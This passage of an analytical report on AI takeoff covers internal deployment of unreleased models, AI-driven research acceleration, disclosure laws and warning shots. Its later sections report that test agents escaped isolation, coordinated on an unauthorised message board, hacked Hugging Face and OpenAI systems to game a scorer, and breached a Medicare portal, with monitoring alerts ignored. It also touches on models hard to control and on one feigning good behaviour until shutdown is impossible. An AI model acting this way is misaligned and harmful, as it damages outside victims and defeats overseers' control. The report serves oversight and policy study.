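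SSI's next expansion may also cost much more. If $5 billion pays for the first tenfold increase in computing, a second would cost about $50 billion at the same prices, which is more than the company's last known valuation.

### Other ways to do without customers

Revenue would matter much less if training were very cheap. If Byrnes is right that one consumer graphics card is enough, salaries would be the main expense. Fifteen researchers paid $1 million a year each would cost $30 million over two years, less than half a percent of what SSI has raised. A rich enthusiast could pay for that without telling anyone. SSI's experience suggests that training would be more expensive, since its researchers also wanted a new method and ended up asking for ten times the computing. But SSI is only one company, and its method may have little in common with the brain's.

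A government could also pay. The usual precedent is the Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons for about $2 billion and employed around 130,000 people at its peak. Most members of Congress didn't know what they were funding. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. After the first test, in New Mexico in July 1945, the army told newspapers that an ammunition store had exploded. The public found out three weeks later, after the bombing of Hiroshima.

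At its height the project cost about 0.4% of American output a year. The same share today would be around $125 billion, roughly what OpenAI raised in March. So a rich government could afford a project on the scale of a leading AI company, but it would struggle to hide it, because the published budget for all American intelligence agencies has recently been a little over $100 billion a year.

The government could also build a nuclear industry in secret in 1942 because no company was selling reactors. Today, private companies employ most of the leading AI researchers and own most of the chips. If a government took over Tarn, customers would notice when their service got worse, and investors would notice when the company stopped publishing its accounts. Wartime newspapers also cooperated with the censors, which they might not do in peacetime.

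Even the Manhattan Project kept its secret from the public better than from its rivals. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission and guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb. Soviet spies later supplied the details. Foreign intelligence services might similarly learn a good deal about a secret AI project while voters knew nothing about it.

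A developer could most easily avoid selling a superintelligence's forerunner by selling an older model. Suppose a developer called Tarn earns $60 billion a year from last year's model, and releasing its new one would bring in another $20 billion a year. If Tarn keeps the new model private, it forgoes that $20 billion but can still pay its bills with the $60 billion. It would have to release a better model only when a rival did, and that model would only need to be good enough to keep its customers. The public would see roughly what the second-best developer could do, and wouldn't know how far ahead Tarn was.

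This could work even if the older models stopped selling. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of spending, fourteen months without revenue would cost about $82 billion, and OpenAI raised about 1.5 times that in a single round. So the need for money explains why useful AI became public years ago, but it doesn't guarantee that the last and most capable systems before superintelligence will be public too. If investors believed superintelligence was a year away, they might well prefer the company to use its chips to get there first.

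### Which reasons grow stronger

Developers have other reasons to release or withhold a model besides money. Some of these will probably matter more as the models get better.

| Reason | Favours | Likely change as models improve |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Release | Stronger, until investors will pay for the final stretch |
| Competition for customers | Release | Stronger while rivals are close |
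| Recruitment | Release | Weaker if AI does more of the research |
| Feedback from use | Release | Stronger for systems that learn on the job |
| Misuse | Withholding | Stronger |
| Theft | Withholding | Stronger |
| Copying by rivals | Withholding | Stronger |
| Scarce computing | Withholding | Stronger once AI speeds up research |

Selling nothing may never have made recruitment much harder. SSI hired more than 50 people with nothing to show the public, although its chief executive, Gross, left for Meta in 2025.

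Feedback is more important. Customers find faults that a company's own testers miss, and a system like Sutskever's eager teenager would need to learn from real jobs. But a system that mainly does AI research can get nearly all its practice inside the company.

Misuse of a model that can help a student with chemistry homework does little harm, but misuse of one that can design a new virus could kill millions of people, and the developer might face lawsuits or lose its freedom to operate. Sutskever predicts that AI companies will become "much more paranoid" once their systems start to feel powerful. Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were already discussing in November 2026 whether to keep future models for internal use only.

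A model is harder to guard against theft if it runs in dozens of data centres to serve customers. A rival can also copy some of its abilities without stealing it, by asking it many thousands of questions and training a cheaper model on the answers. The more capable the model, the more a rival gains from this copying. A developer can limit copying by watching for suspicious accounts, but the surest protection is to have no outside users.

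The effect of scarce computing is harder to judge, because better models make a chip more valuable to customers as well as to researchers. Suppose one of Tarn's chips can do $100 worth of engineering work in an hour. If Tarn is the only company with such a system, it might charge customers $90 an hour. If three rivals sell something similar, the price may fall to $5, even though the work is still worth $100 to whoever gets it done. Tarn could then gain more by using the chip for its own research, if that research is worth more than $5 an hour.

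Competition forces companies to offer better products while they need customers, but it also lowers the prices they can charge. A company that can pay its bills for a year or two without new products may therefore decide not to sell its best system, because the revenue wouldn't justify the chips needed to run it.

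## Capable systems that stay inside the companies that build them

A company that doesn't sell its best system can still use it internally. The most valuable use is probably AI research, since a good artificial researcher helps build a better one. If this works well enough, AI could go from human level to superintelligence inside one company, which might keep selling ordinary products throughout.

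### How the last stretch could be hidden

Stix and colleagues describe a loop in which a company uses a system that can do part of its researchers' work to help build the next one. The next system can do more of the work, so the company switches to it as soon as it runs. Each system takes less time to build than the one before, and people do a smaller share of the building.

Release doesn't speed up as much. Before releasing a system, a company has to test it for dangers, add safeguards against misuse, turn it into a product and find the chips to serve customers. AI can help with some of this, but outside testers still need time to find faults, and regulators work at their usual speed. By the time a system goes on sale, the company's researchers may already be using one two generations newer.

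A system can also be useful inside a company without being deployable. The contract-drafting program from earlier, which put an unwanted clause in one contract in forty, was no use to law firms. But an engineer who expects mistakes and can check the output in minutes could make good use of a program that got 39 experiments in 40 right. Stix and colleagues add that companies have less reason to make an internal system safe, because customers won't see its faults and because safeguards often make a system less capable.

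Suppose that Tarn, the imaginary company, releases each system six months after finishing it, so the public is six months behind. If Tarn's systems then make its research ten times faster and release still takes six months, Tarn will make as much progress in those six months as it used to make in five years, and the public will be behind by that much. This is like the public in December 2026 having only the systems of December 2021, before ChatGPT existed. To keep the public behind by only six months of progress at the old pace, Tarn would have to release each system within about 18 days of finishing it.

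The factor of ten has to apply to progress itself. If AI writes Tarn's code ten times faster but the researchers spend most of the week waiting for experiments to finish, progress might only double. A six-month lag would then hide one year of progress at the original pace.

Stix and colleagues work through a milder case of this kind. They assume that better algorithms now cut the computing needed to train an equally good system to a third each year, and that with AI's help they would cut it to a ninth. That saving would normally take two years (3 × 3 = 9), so the company makes a year of progress in six months. This doubles the speed of progress, although Stix and colleagues call it tripling the rate. Tripling the speed would cut the computing to a twenty-seventh each year.

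Outsiders could easily miss progress like this. Analysts would probably notice if Tarn bought the chips and electricity for ten times the computing power, but Tarn wouldn't have to buy anything if it found a better algorithm.

The best-known story about such a loop is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025. It follows an invented company called OpenBrain. In early 2026, AI assistants speed up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by 50%. In January 2027, the company has a system that triples the pace. It keeps this system private, officially because of the dangers but really because it wants to concentrate on research. A much better system follows in March, and OpenBrain releases a smaller, cheaper version of it to the public in July. By September, OpenBrain has a successor that makes about a year's worth of progress every week. Most people first hear of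 it in October, when somebody leaks a memo to a newspaper. In one of the story's two endings, superintelligence arrives by the end of the year.

In this story, the public gets something close to a human-level system for only a few months, and it is already badly out of date when released. At September's pace, a four-month delay like the one from March to July would leave the public about 17 years of progress behind. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose these speeds themselves, so the story isn't evidence that events will go this way, but people can compare its dates with what happens.

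### Signs of a gap

The clearest public evidence comes from mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by a model it hadn't released, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that three of the manuscripts contained a sign error.

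The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20. Levent Alpöge, the mathematician at Anthropic who released it, had worked with an unreleased research version of Claude. Mowshowitz relays in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge guided the approach at first but was "far outpaced" towards the end. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so anybody can check it, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Nobody outside Anthropic can use the model that helped to find it.

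People know about these abilities because the companies wanted to show them off. If the companies had instead used the same models that autumn to make training runs more efficient, they would have had good reason to publish nothing.

It is harder to say how much better the unreleased models are. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds its own successors.) Some of the unreleased models' results may therefore come from the extra computing, and a customer with an enormous budget might get some of the same results from a released model.

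People who work with the models think the unreleased ones are far more powerful than the public ones. More than two dozen sources told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI both have such models, and that many employees no longer believe they can be released safely (Mills 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). In internal tests, the models have been difficult or impossible to control. Some staff think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

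Mills also writes that the internal models do not yet far surpass human intellect in virtually every field. This report defines superintelligence in almost exactly those terms, so by Mills's account the middle stage isn't over.

OpenAI replied that it has adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may slow down or hold back even when this is costly. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. In the replies Axios reported, neither company disputed that stronger models exist. But the sources are anonymous, and people who worry about a model may overestimate what it can do.

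The length of the delay is known for a few systems. GPT-4 spent six months inside OpenAI before its release in March 2023. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, which imitates a person's voice, in late 2022 and showed it to the public in early 2024. Stix and colleagues also cite an Anthropic employee who said that in May 2022 the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT. That was six months before ChatGPT came out and about ten months before Anthropic released its own chatbot.

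More recent cases are harder to classify because companies now release different parts of a model's ability to different people. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a description of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls the company's most capable model to date, but ordinary customers couldn't use it. The Deep View's *Inside OpenAI's case for an AI New Deal* reports that the launch was part of Project Glasswing, an initiative to secure critical software before attackers got similar AI. The launch was a public release by the definition used here, since people outside the company had access, but it gave the public almost no experience of the model.

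By late June, Anthropic had released a newer model in two forms. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 as the version for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and computer security, and Claude Mythos 5 as a less restricted version of the same model. Fable 5 passes requests for help with hacking to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks, and far worse than Mythos 5.

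Ordinary users got a model of roughly Mythos Preview's general ability less than three months after the announcement. The full lag also includes however long Anthropic had been using it internally before then. Users still did not have access to Mythos Preview's hacking skills. Release lags can differ by ability, and they will probably be longest for the most dangerous ones.

OpenAI did something similar with its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company slowed the release in August because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety rules. On September 1, OpenAI decided that Astra had reached that level for cybersecurity and announced a broad release anyway. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that only trusted testers would get the strongest hacking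 abilities at first.

In August, Anthropic disclosed a system it called Model 2, which was more capable than Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used both models heavily for coding and generating training data, but the company had no plans to release Model 2. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory versions of models that it doesn't intend to sell.

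Model 2 is the best case for measuring the gap, but two measurements give different pictures of its size. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, or about one month of progress. On a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8% to Mythos 5's 50.3%. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic didn't bother to give it general skills that its job didn't require. That seems plausible, and if so, a general index can make an internal model look ordinary when it is unusually good at the research used to develop its successors.

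### How much of the research AI already does

The hidden route needs AI that makes research much faster, and several companies have tried to measure whether they have it. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, describes the method. The company took about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July and sorted them into categories. One copy of Claude looked into how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy graded how much of it AI did, on a scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (AI alone).

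"Led" means level 4, where a person gives a general instruction and then only supervises. None of the work reached level 5. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

A model that grades its own contribution might overstate it, and a share of tasks doesn't measure speed. If the tasks that Claude led had taken 26% of everyone's time and now took none, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speed-up would have to come from work that people and AI do together.

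Claude's judgment has also improved. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Anthropic compared Claude's choice of what to do next with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude's choice was at least as good 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This improvement matters more than the amount of code Claude writes, because deciding what to try next is the kind of open-ended work that Epoch's staff found models bad at.

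The most thorough outside check comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Between August and October, a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in computing doesn't explain it.

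The estimate is rough. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when the team included models from other companies. Lorica also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so messier research may not have sped up as much. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

Mowshowitz considers this several months ahead of *AI 2027*'s schedule. But in that scenario, OpenBrain progresses three times as fast by January 2027 and at least ten times as fast within the following year. Most of the acceleration that would keep the last stage of development out of public view hasn't happened yet.

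Even if research is only twice as fast, a three-month wait for a new level of ability leaves ordinary users as far behind as a six-month wait used to. That is about as far behind as they were with GPT-4.

Anthropic was more cautious when it released Fable 5.1, judging the model to be well below its human researchers and engineers, and its effect on the company's research to be in line with the existing trend. This is compatible with Claude leading a quarter of the work, if that quarter is mostly the easier part. But progress that follows the existing trend can still be fast. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

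Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of ability had risen steadily, and one new model had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and a bigger effort.

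A month later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The models released in between may have brought the speed-up, or an executive talking about a successful autumn may use the term more loosely than a team measuring an index. The measurement deserves more weight, but it is also older, and two months can matter in this field.

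The Google figures are a warning against inferring acceleration from the share of code that AI writes. AI writes most of the code at both Google and Anthropic, but only one of them had found a clear acceleration by October.

Outsiders also got less precise information about Anthropic than METR did. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company's public report in August described AI as speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated from the private data that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was accurate, but most readers would have assumed a lower figure.

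According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative, explaining that it could help rival developers. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the 2021 debate and now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy, but outsiders have to take such judgments largely on trust.

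### What the law makes companies report

Most rules for AI start at release, as rules for cars and medicines do. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued in January 2025 that this doesn't suit AI, because thieves can steal an unreleased model, employees can misuse it, and the model can sabotage research or copy itself elsewhere while staff are still testing it. METR wanted companies to test for dangerous abilities before wide internal use, and to disclose those abilities even when the model isn't public.

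Some newer laws do cover internal use:

| Rule | Covers internal use? | What companies report | To whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes, explicitly | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | State Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| | | Critical safety incidents | The same office | 15 days |
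| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Yes | Periodic risk summaries | New office in the state's financial regulator | Periodically |
| | | Safety incidents | The same office | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Disputed | Reports on each model's risks | EU AI Office | Before the model goes on the market |
| | | Serious incidents | AI Office and national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
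| Bills before the US Congress | Varies | Nothing yet | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | No deadline until one becomes law |

SB 53 also makes large developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use only internally. If an incident puts lives in immediate danger, a company must tell the authorities within 24 hours. The law protects certain employees who report such dangers, which could matter a great deal when several hundred people know about a secret model.

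But its definition of an incident is narrow. It covers deaths and injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, catastrophic harm, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. A jump in ability doesn't count, so if a new system made Tarn's research ten times faster and behaved perfectly, Tarn would have nothing to report within 15 days. The state would find out from the next quarterly summary, if Tarn thought the change affected catastrophic risk. The public might not find out at all, because the summaries are exempt from California's public-records law.

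Whole companies can also fall outside the law's main duties, which apply only to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have used over 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model. A straight-shot company with billions from investors but no customers would have no revenue. Byrnes's brain-like AI would take about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, one five-thousandth of the threshold. The law therefore covers a large company that sells language models and keeps capable systems internal, but not these other ways of skipping deployable human-level systems.

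The RAISE Act follows California's law closely but sets a shorter deadline, three days, for reporting incidents. It has the same weakness, since the deadline applies only after something has gone wrong.

It is less clear whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system on the market or "into service", and Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that using a system in-house can count. On this reading, the Act would probably apply if Tarn's engineers in Dublin used an unreleased system to build the next product. It might apply even if the system ran in Texas and only its output reached Dublin.

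The Act exempts systems that a company develops and uses only for scientific research. No court has settled whether this covers a system that does AI research. A company might say it does, but Apollo Research argues that research aimed at a product isn't purely scientific. By that argument, a company with no planned products would have a better claim to the exemption than one that sells chatbots, even if its system were just as powerful.

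The voluntary code of practice gives the details. Signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious security breach, such as the theft of a model. They must also update their reports at least every six months for their most capable models on the market, but this doesn't cover a model like Model 2, which hasn't been put on the market.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals before Congress, all of which would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so a model kept inside the company might never go through approval. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see unreleased systems at work. Most of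 its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

Until legislation passes, an individual member of Congress can only request information from AI companies, though a congressional committee could subpoena it. In August, Representative Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic about security incidents involving its models. Casar (2026) complained that the reply didn't include the logs he had requested or address how often internally deployed models had acted outside their permitted environment in the past year.

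Companies have shared some information that no law required. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to let outside evaluators work in its offices with access comparable to its own risk staff's.

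In November OpenAI published a curve showing how well its models since GPT-3.5 predict text after the first stage of training, and Anthropic published its own on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, finds the comparison useful but warns that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Two companies could have identical curves even if one had a model that was much better at doing research.

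*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a more systematic list. It sorts the information into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, and weighs the benefits and risks of disclosing each kind. Tarn might then disclose how well its unreleased system does AI research, how many copies are running and what they work on, how it monitors them, and who has the power to stop them. It could publish some of this and report the rest privately to regulators, which would partly address the worry about helping rivals.

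The usage figures might be the most revealing. A regulator who learned that Tarn had moved half its chips from serving customers to running 200,000 copies of an unnamed system would know that the company was using a capable system internally, whatever the benchmark scores were.

But the regulator would need to learn it quickly. Anthropic's August report described the company as it had been a month earlier, and California's usual schedule allows three months between summaries. If research runs ten times faster, Tarn makes as much progress in those three months as it used to make in 30.

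## Which warning shots would remain

Outsiders don't have to wait for a company's quarterly summary to learn what its systems can do, because something may go visibly wrong first. Many people who expect a gradual takeoff count on a warning shot, a limited harm or near miss that reveals a danger in time. Five conditions have to hold for one to happen:

1. A weaker system misbehaves.
2. The harm is limited.
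3. People outside the developer learn of it.
4. They trace it to the right cause.
5. Time remains to act.

Suppose each condition has an 80% chance of holding if the earlier ones hold. A single incident then has about a 33% chance of becoming a warning shot, and five unrelated incidents have about an 86% chance of producing at least one. A long middle stage with many accidents would therefore probably produce a warning, even if people learned nothing from most of them.

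The trouble is that when the middle stage is missing, the same condition tends to fail every time.

| How the stage goes missing | Condition that fails | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds a human-level forerunner | A weaker system misbehaves | No weaker system of the same kind exists |
| A developer builds one that is unfit for use | People trace the harm to the right cause | Its failures look like ordinary bad engineering |
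| A developer keeps it inside the company | People outside learn of it | Only staff see what it does |
| A developer releases it just before superintelligence | Time remains to act | Courts and legislatures need more than a few months |

Limited harm isn't in the table because it depends more on the AI than on who can use it. A system able to do irreversible damage might do it the first time it misbehaves. One that expects people to switch it off might behave well until they no longer can.

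### Waiting for an alarm

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, doubted that any event would get people to act together. He started from a psychology experiment in which smoke drifted into a room where students were filling in forms. Students alone in the room reported the smoke 75% of the time. When three students sat together, somebody reported it only 38% of the time, because each saw the other two staying calm.

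Yudkowsky thinks they were more afraid of looking foolish than of wasting effort. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody feels silly for leaving. He argued that AI will have no such alarm. In a passage reprinted in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter*, he warned that people who wait for one will "not act at all until after it’s essentially over, in the average case".

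An alarm in this sense is different from a warning shot, which the explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* illustrates with an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could have been a fire alarm if experts had agreed beforehand that human-level AI would soon follow. They hadn't, and when AI reached gold-medal standard in 2025, people still disagreed about how much time was left.

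The opposing view is that gradual progress will make the danger hard to ignore, because weaker systems will have many chances to fail in smaller ways first. The forum post *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* describes the same early upheaval that Christiano expects, with everything "already really weird" before anyone's survival is at stake. It considers slow takeoff more likely to end well overall, though not clearly safer in every respect.

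Yudkowsky could accept that smaller failures will come first. His claim is about how people react to them, so an incident would refute it only if a serious response followed.

### A warning everybody could see

The coronavirus pandemic is a discouraging example. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, considered three advantages that people expect from a slow takeoff: experience to learn from, warning signs, and time to agree that there is a problem. Governments had all three with the coronavirus, and many still responded badly.

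They had seen SARS, a related disease, in 2003, but most didn't apply its lessons. The signs were plain by February 2020, yet many countries wasted a month when they could have stocked up on protective equipment and tests. As late as March, some articles dismissed the disease as no worse than flu.

Experience didn't fix this quickly either. In spring 2020, the British government learned how much harm a delay could do. That December, with a faster-spreading variant already in the country, it still put off stricter Covid measures, partly because it didn't want to cancel Christmas.

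A company can switch off a dangerous AI model, which nobody can do with a virus, but it may lose a lot of money by doing so. Hardly anyone has practised for an AI that misbehaves, whereas health officials had dealt with epidemics before and had plans for them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It gave the work to agents, which are copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own. It meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Agents stuck on the unsolved tasks found a way to exchange messages, got onto the internet and searched for answers.

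The agents ended up breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for researchers. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated in August. METR (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that 700 of them joined the attack. They most often did so to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it.

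The harm was limited, largely because the agents were only trying to pass a test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets and took administrator-level control of part of its cloud infrastructure. Agents with that much access and a more ambitious goal could have done far more damage.

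Outsiders found out because the agents had attacked another company. Hugging Face's security team noticed the intruder, stopped it and told the public on July 16, without knowing whose it was. OpenAI didn't know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until July 20, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI announced the connection the next day.

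OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for about eight weeks but missed what they meant, even though its staff were best placed to understand these agents. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board and other agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged similar activity, and the staff on call let the test continue.

### Finding the right cause

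People can draw different lessons from the attack depending on which cause they blame. If the agents got out because the isolation was weak, the remedy is stronger isolation. But if training had taught them to cheat, stronger isolation would make it harder for them to get out without making them less inclined to cheat.

OpenAI found evidence for both. In some training runs, agents had earned rewards for answers they got by breaking out of the task, which may have encouraged this behavior. OpenAI also hadn't applied its usual monitoring to these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

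Even the identity of the model responsible was unclear at first. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) attributed the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model", a term that suggests a product close to release. A week later, it explained that the second model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. Greenblatt estimates that Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

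The outside investigation by METR and Redwood was useful but narrow. OpenAI limited it to the agents' behaviour, almost entirely between July 7 and July 13, and excluded the company's safeguards and its own investigation. METR and Redwood received about 1,300 transcripts and took no payment, but they couldn't question the model behind most of the attack.

Critics in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that OpenAI could also redact the report, and that investigators depend on the company's goodwill for future access. One reader noted that the investigators had relied heavily on GPT-5.6 to read the transcripts, even though the model had taken part in the attack and tended to describe the agents' conduct too kindly. Using that model to look for a cause is awkward, but people can't easily read so much material by themselves.

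METR wants companies to log such incidents routinely and have the worst ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. The investigators would try to find out what motives lay behind the behaviour and how training produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### The Medicare portal

The attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to search its older records, and it found another incident. On June 18, an internal agent researching medical spending had broken into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved public and non-public data, though OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patients' records.

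| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break in | From July 10 | June 18 |
| OpenAI knows that its agents did it | July 20 | By August 12 |
| The victim knows of the break-in | By July 16, through its own security team | September 11, through OpenAI's email |
| The public knows | July 16, and July 21 for OpenAI's part | By September 24 |

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) calculates from the prime minister's dates that OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government about the breach. For up to 55 of those days, OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach. For at least the other 29, it knew but hadn't told the government. A strict reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have removed most of the 29 days but none of the 55. To shorten the time before discovery, companies would have to watch their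 agents more closely.

The news then moved slowly within the Australian government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and texts released to parliament. OpenAI had written to an inbox where members of the public can report security flaws, and nobody looked at the message for almost 36 hours. The cybersecurity team then handled it like any other such report, confirming the flaw and working to fix it. The prime minister's office didn't hear about the breach until nine days after the email arrived.

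Even after OpenAI disclosed the incident, officials were slow to see that it was more than a routine website vulnerability. An AI had used the vulnerability to break in while looking up health spending. The government's own inquiry, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found that the government's procedures worked for malicious attacks but weren't designed to recognise a new kind of incident. Staff weren't sure whether this incident was a new kind, so they didn't consider its wider implications early on.

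### Release and disclosure

An internal research model drove most of the attack on Hugging Face, and an internal agent breached the Medicare portal. A system therefore doesn't have to be for sale to serve as a warning shot.

Internal systems may even reveal some dangers sooner than products, because developers often test them with fewer safeguards. OpenAI later found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test when they ran with ChatGPT's usual setup and instructions. If customers had used the prototype only in that form, they might have seen nothing alarming for a long time.

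But an incident can serve as a warning only if someone outside the company finds out about it. Hugging Face caught its intruder, while Australian officials did not notice for 84 days that an AI had broken into one of their systems. They might never have known if OpenAI hadn't written to them.

Better isolation will make disclosure more important. Suppose that Tarn, the imaginary company, responds to these events by ensuring its agents can never reach the internet. The next time they misbehave, they will break into only Tarn's own computers. The world will be safer, but there will be no outside victim to raise the alarm. OpenAI's agents had already broken into the company's own research systems that July, and the public knows about it because OpenAI published an account.

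### What followed

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and it reacted faster than any government. It paused one stage of training for its newest models and put its largest planned run on hold. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. These changes are substantial, but the company still announced a broad release of Astra in September.

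In August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states asked it to preserve documents. On September 29, a public interest law group sued, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). California sued on November 16, and OpenAI complained that the state's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). OpenAI has a point, since Anthropic and Meta had admitted that their models also hacked real systems during testing.

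Australia took the strongest action, in response to the less damaging of the two incidents. On November 10 its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose fines. According to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), developers would have to keep their models secure during development as well as after release, and quickly report any "misaligned behavior". It is still unclear whether the breach broke any existing Australian law.

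This is a better response than Yudkowsky's essay would lead you to expect. Two incidents that did little lasting damage led to lawsuits, a pause in training and a plan for a national regulator, all within five months of the Hugging Face attack. But some of the response resembled the inaction of the students in the smoky room. OpenAI's on-call staff saw an alert and let the test continue, and Congress still hasn't passed any of its bills on frontier AI.

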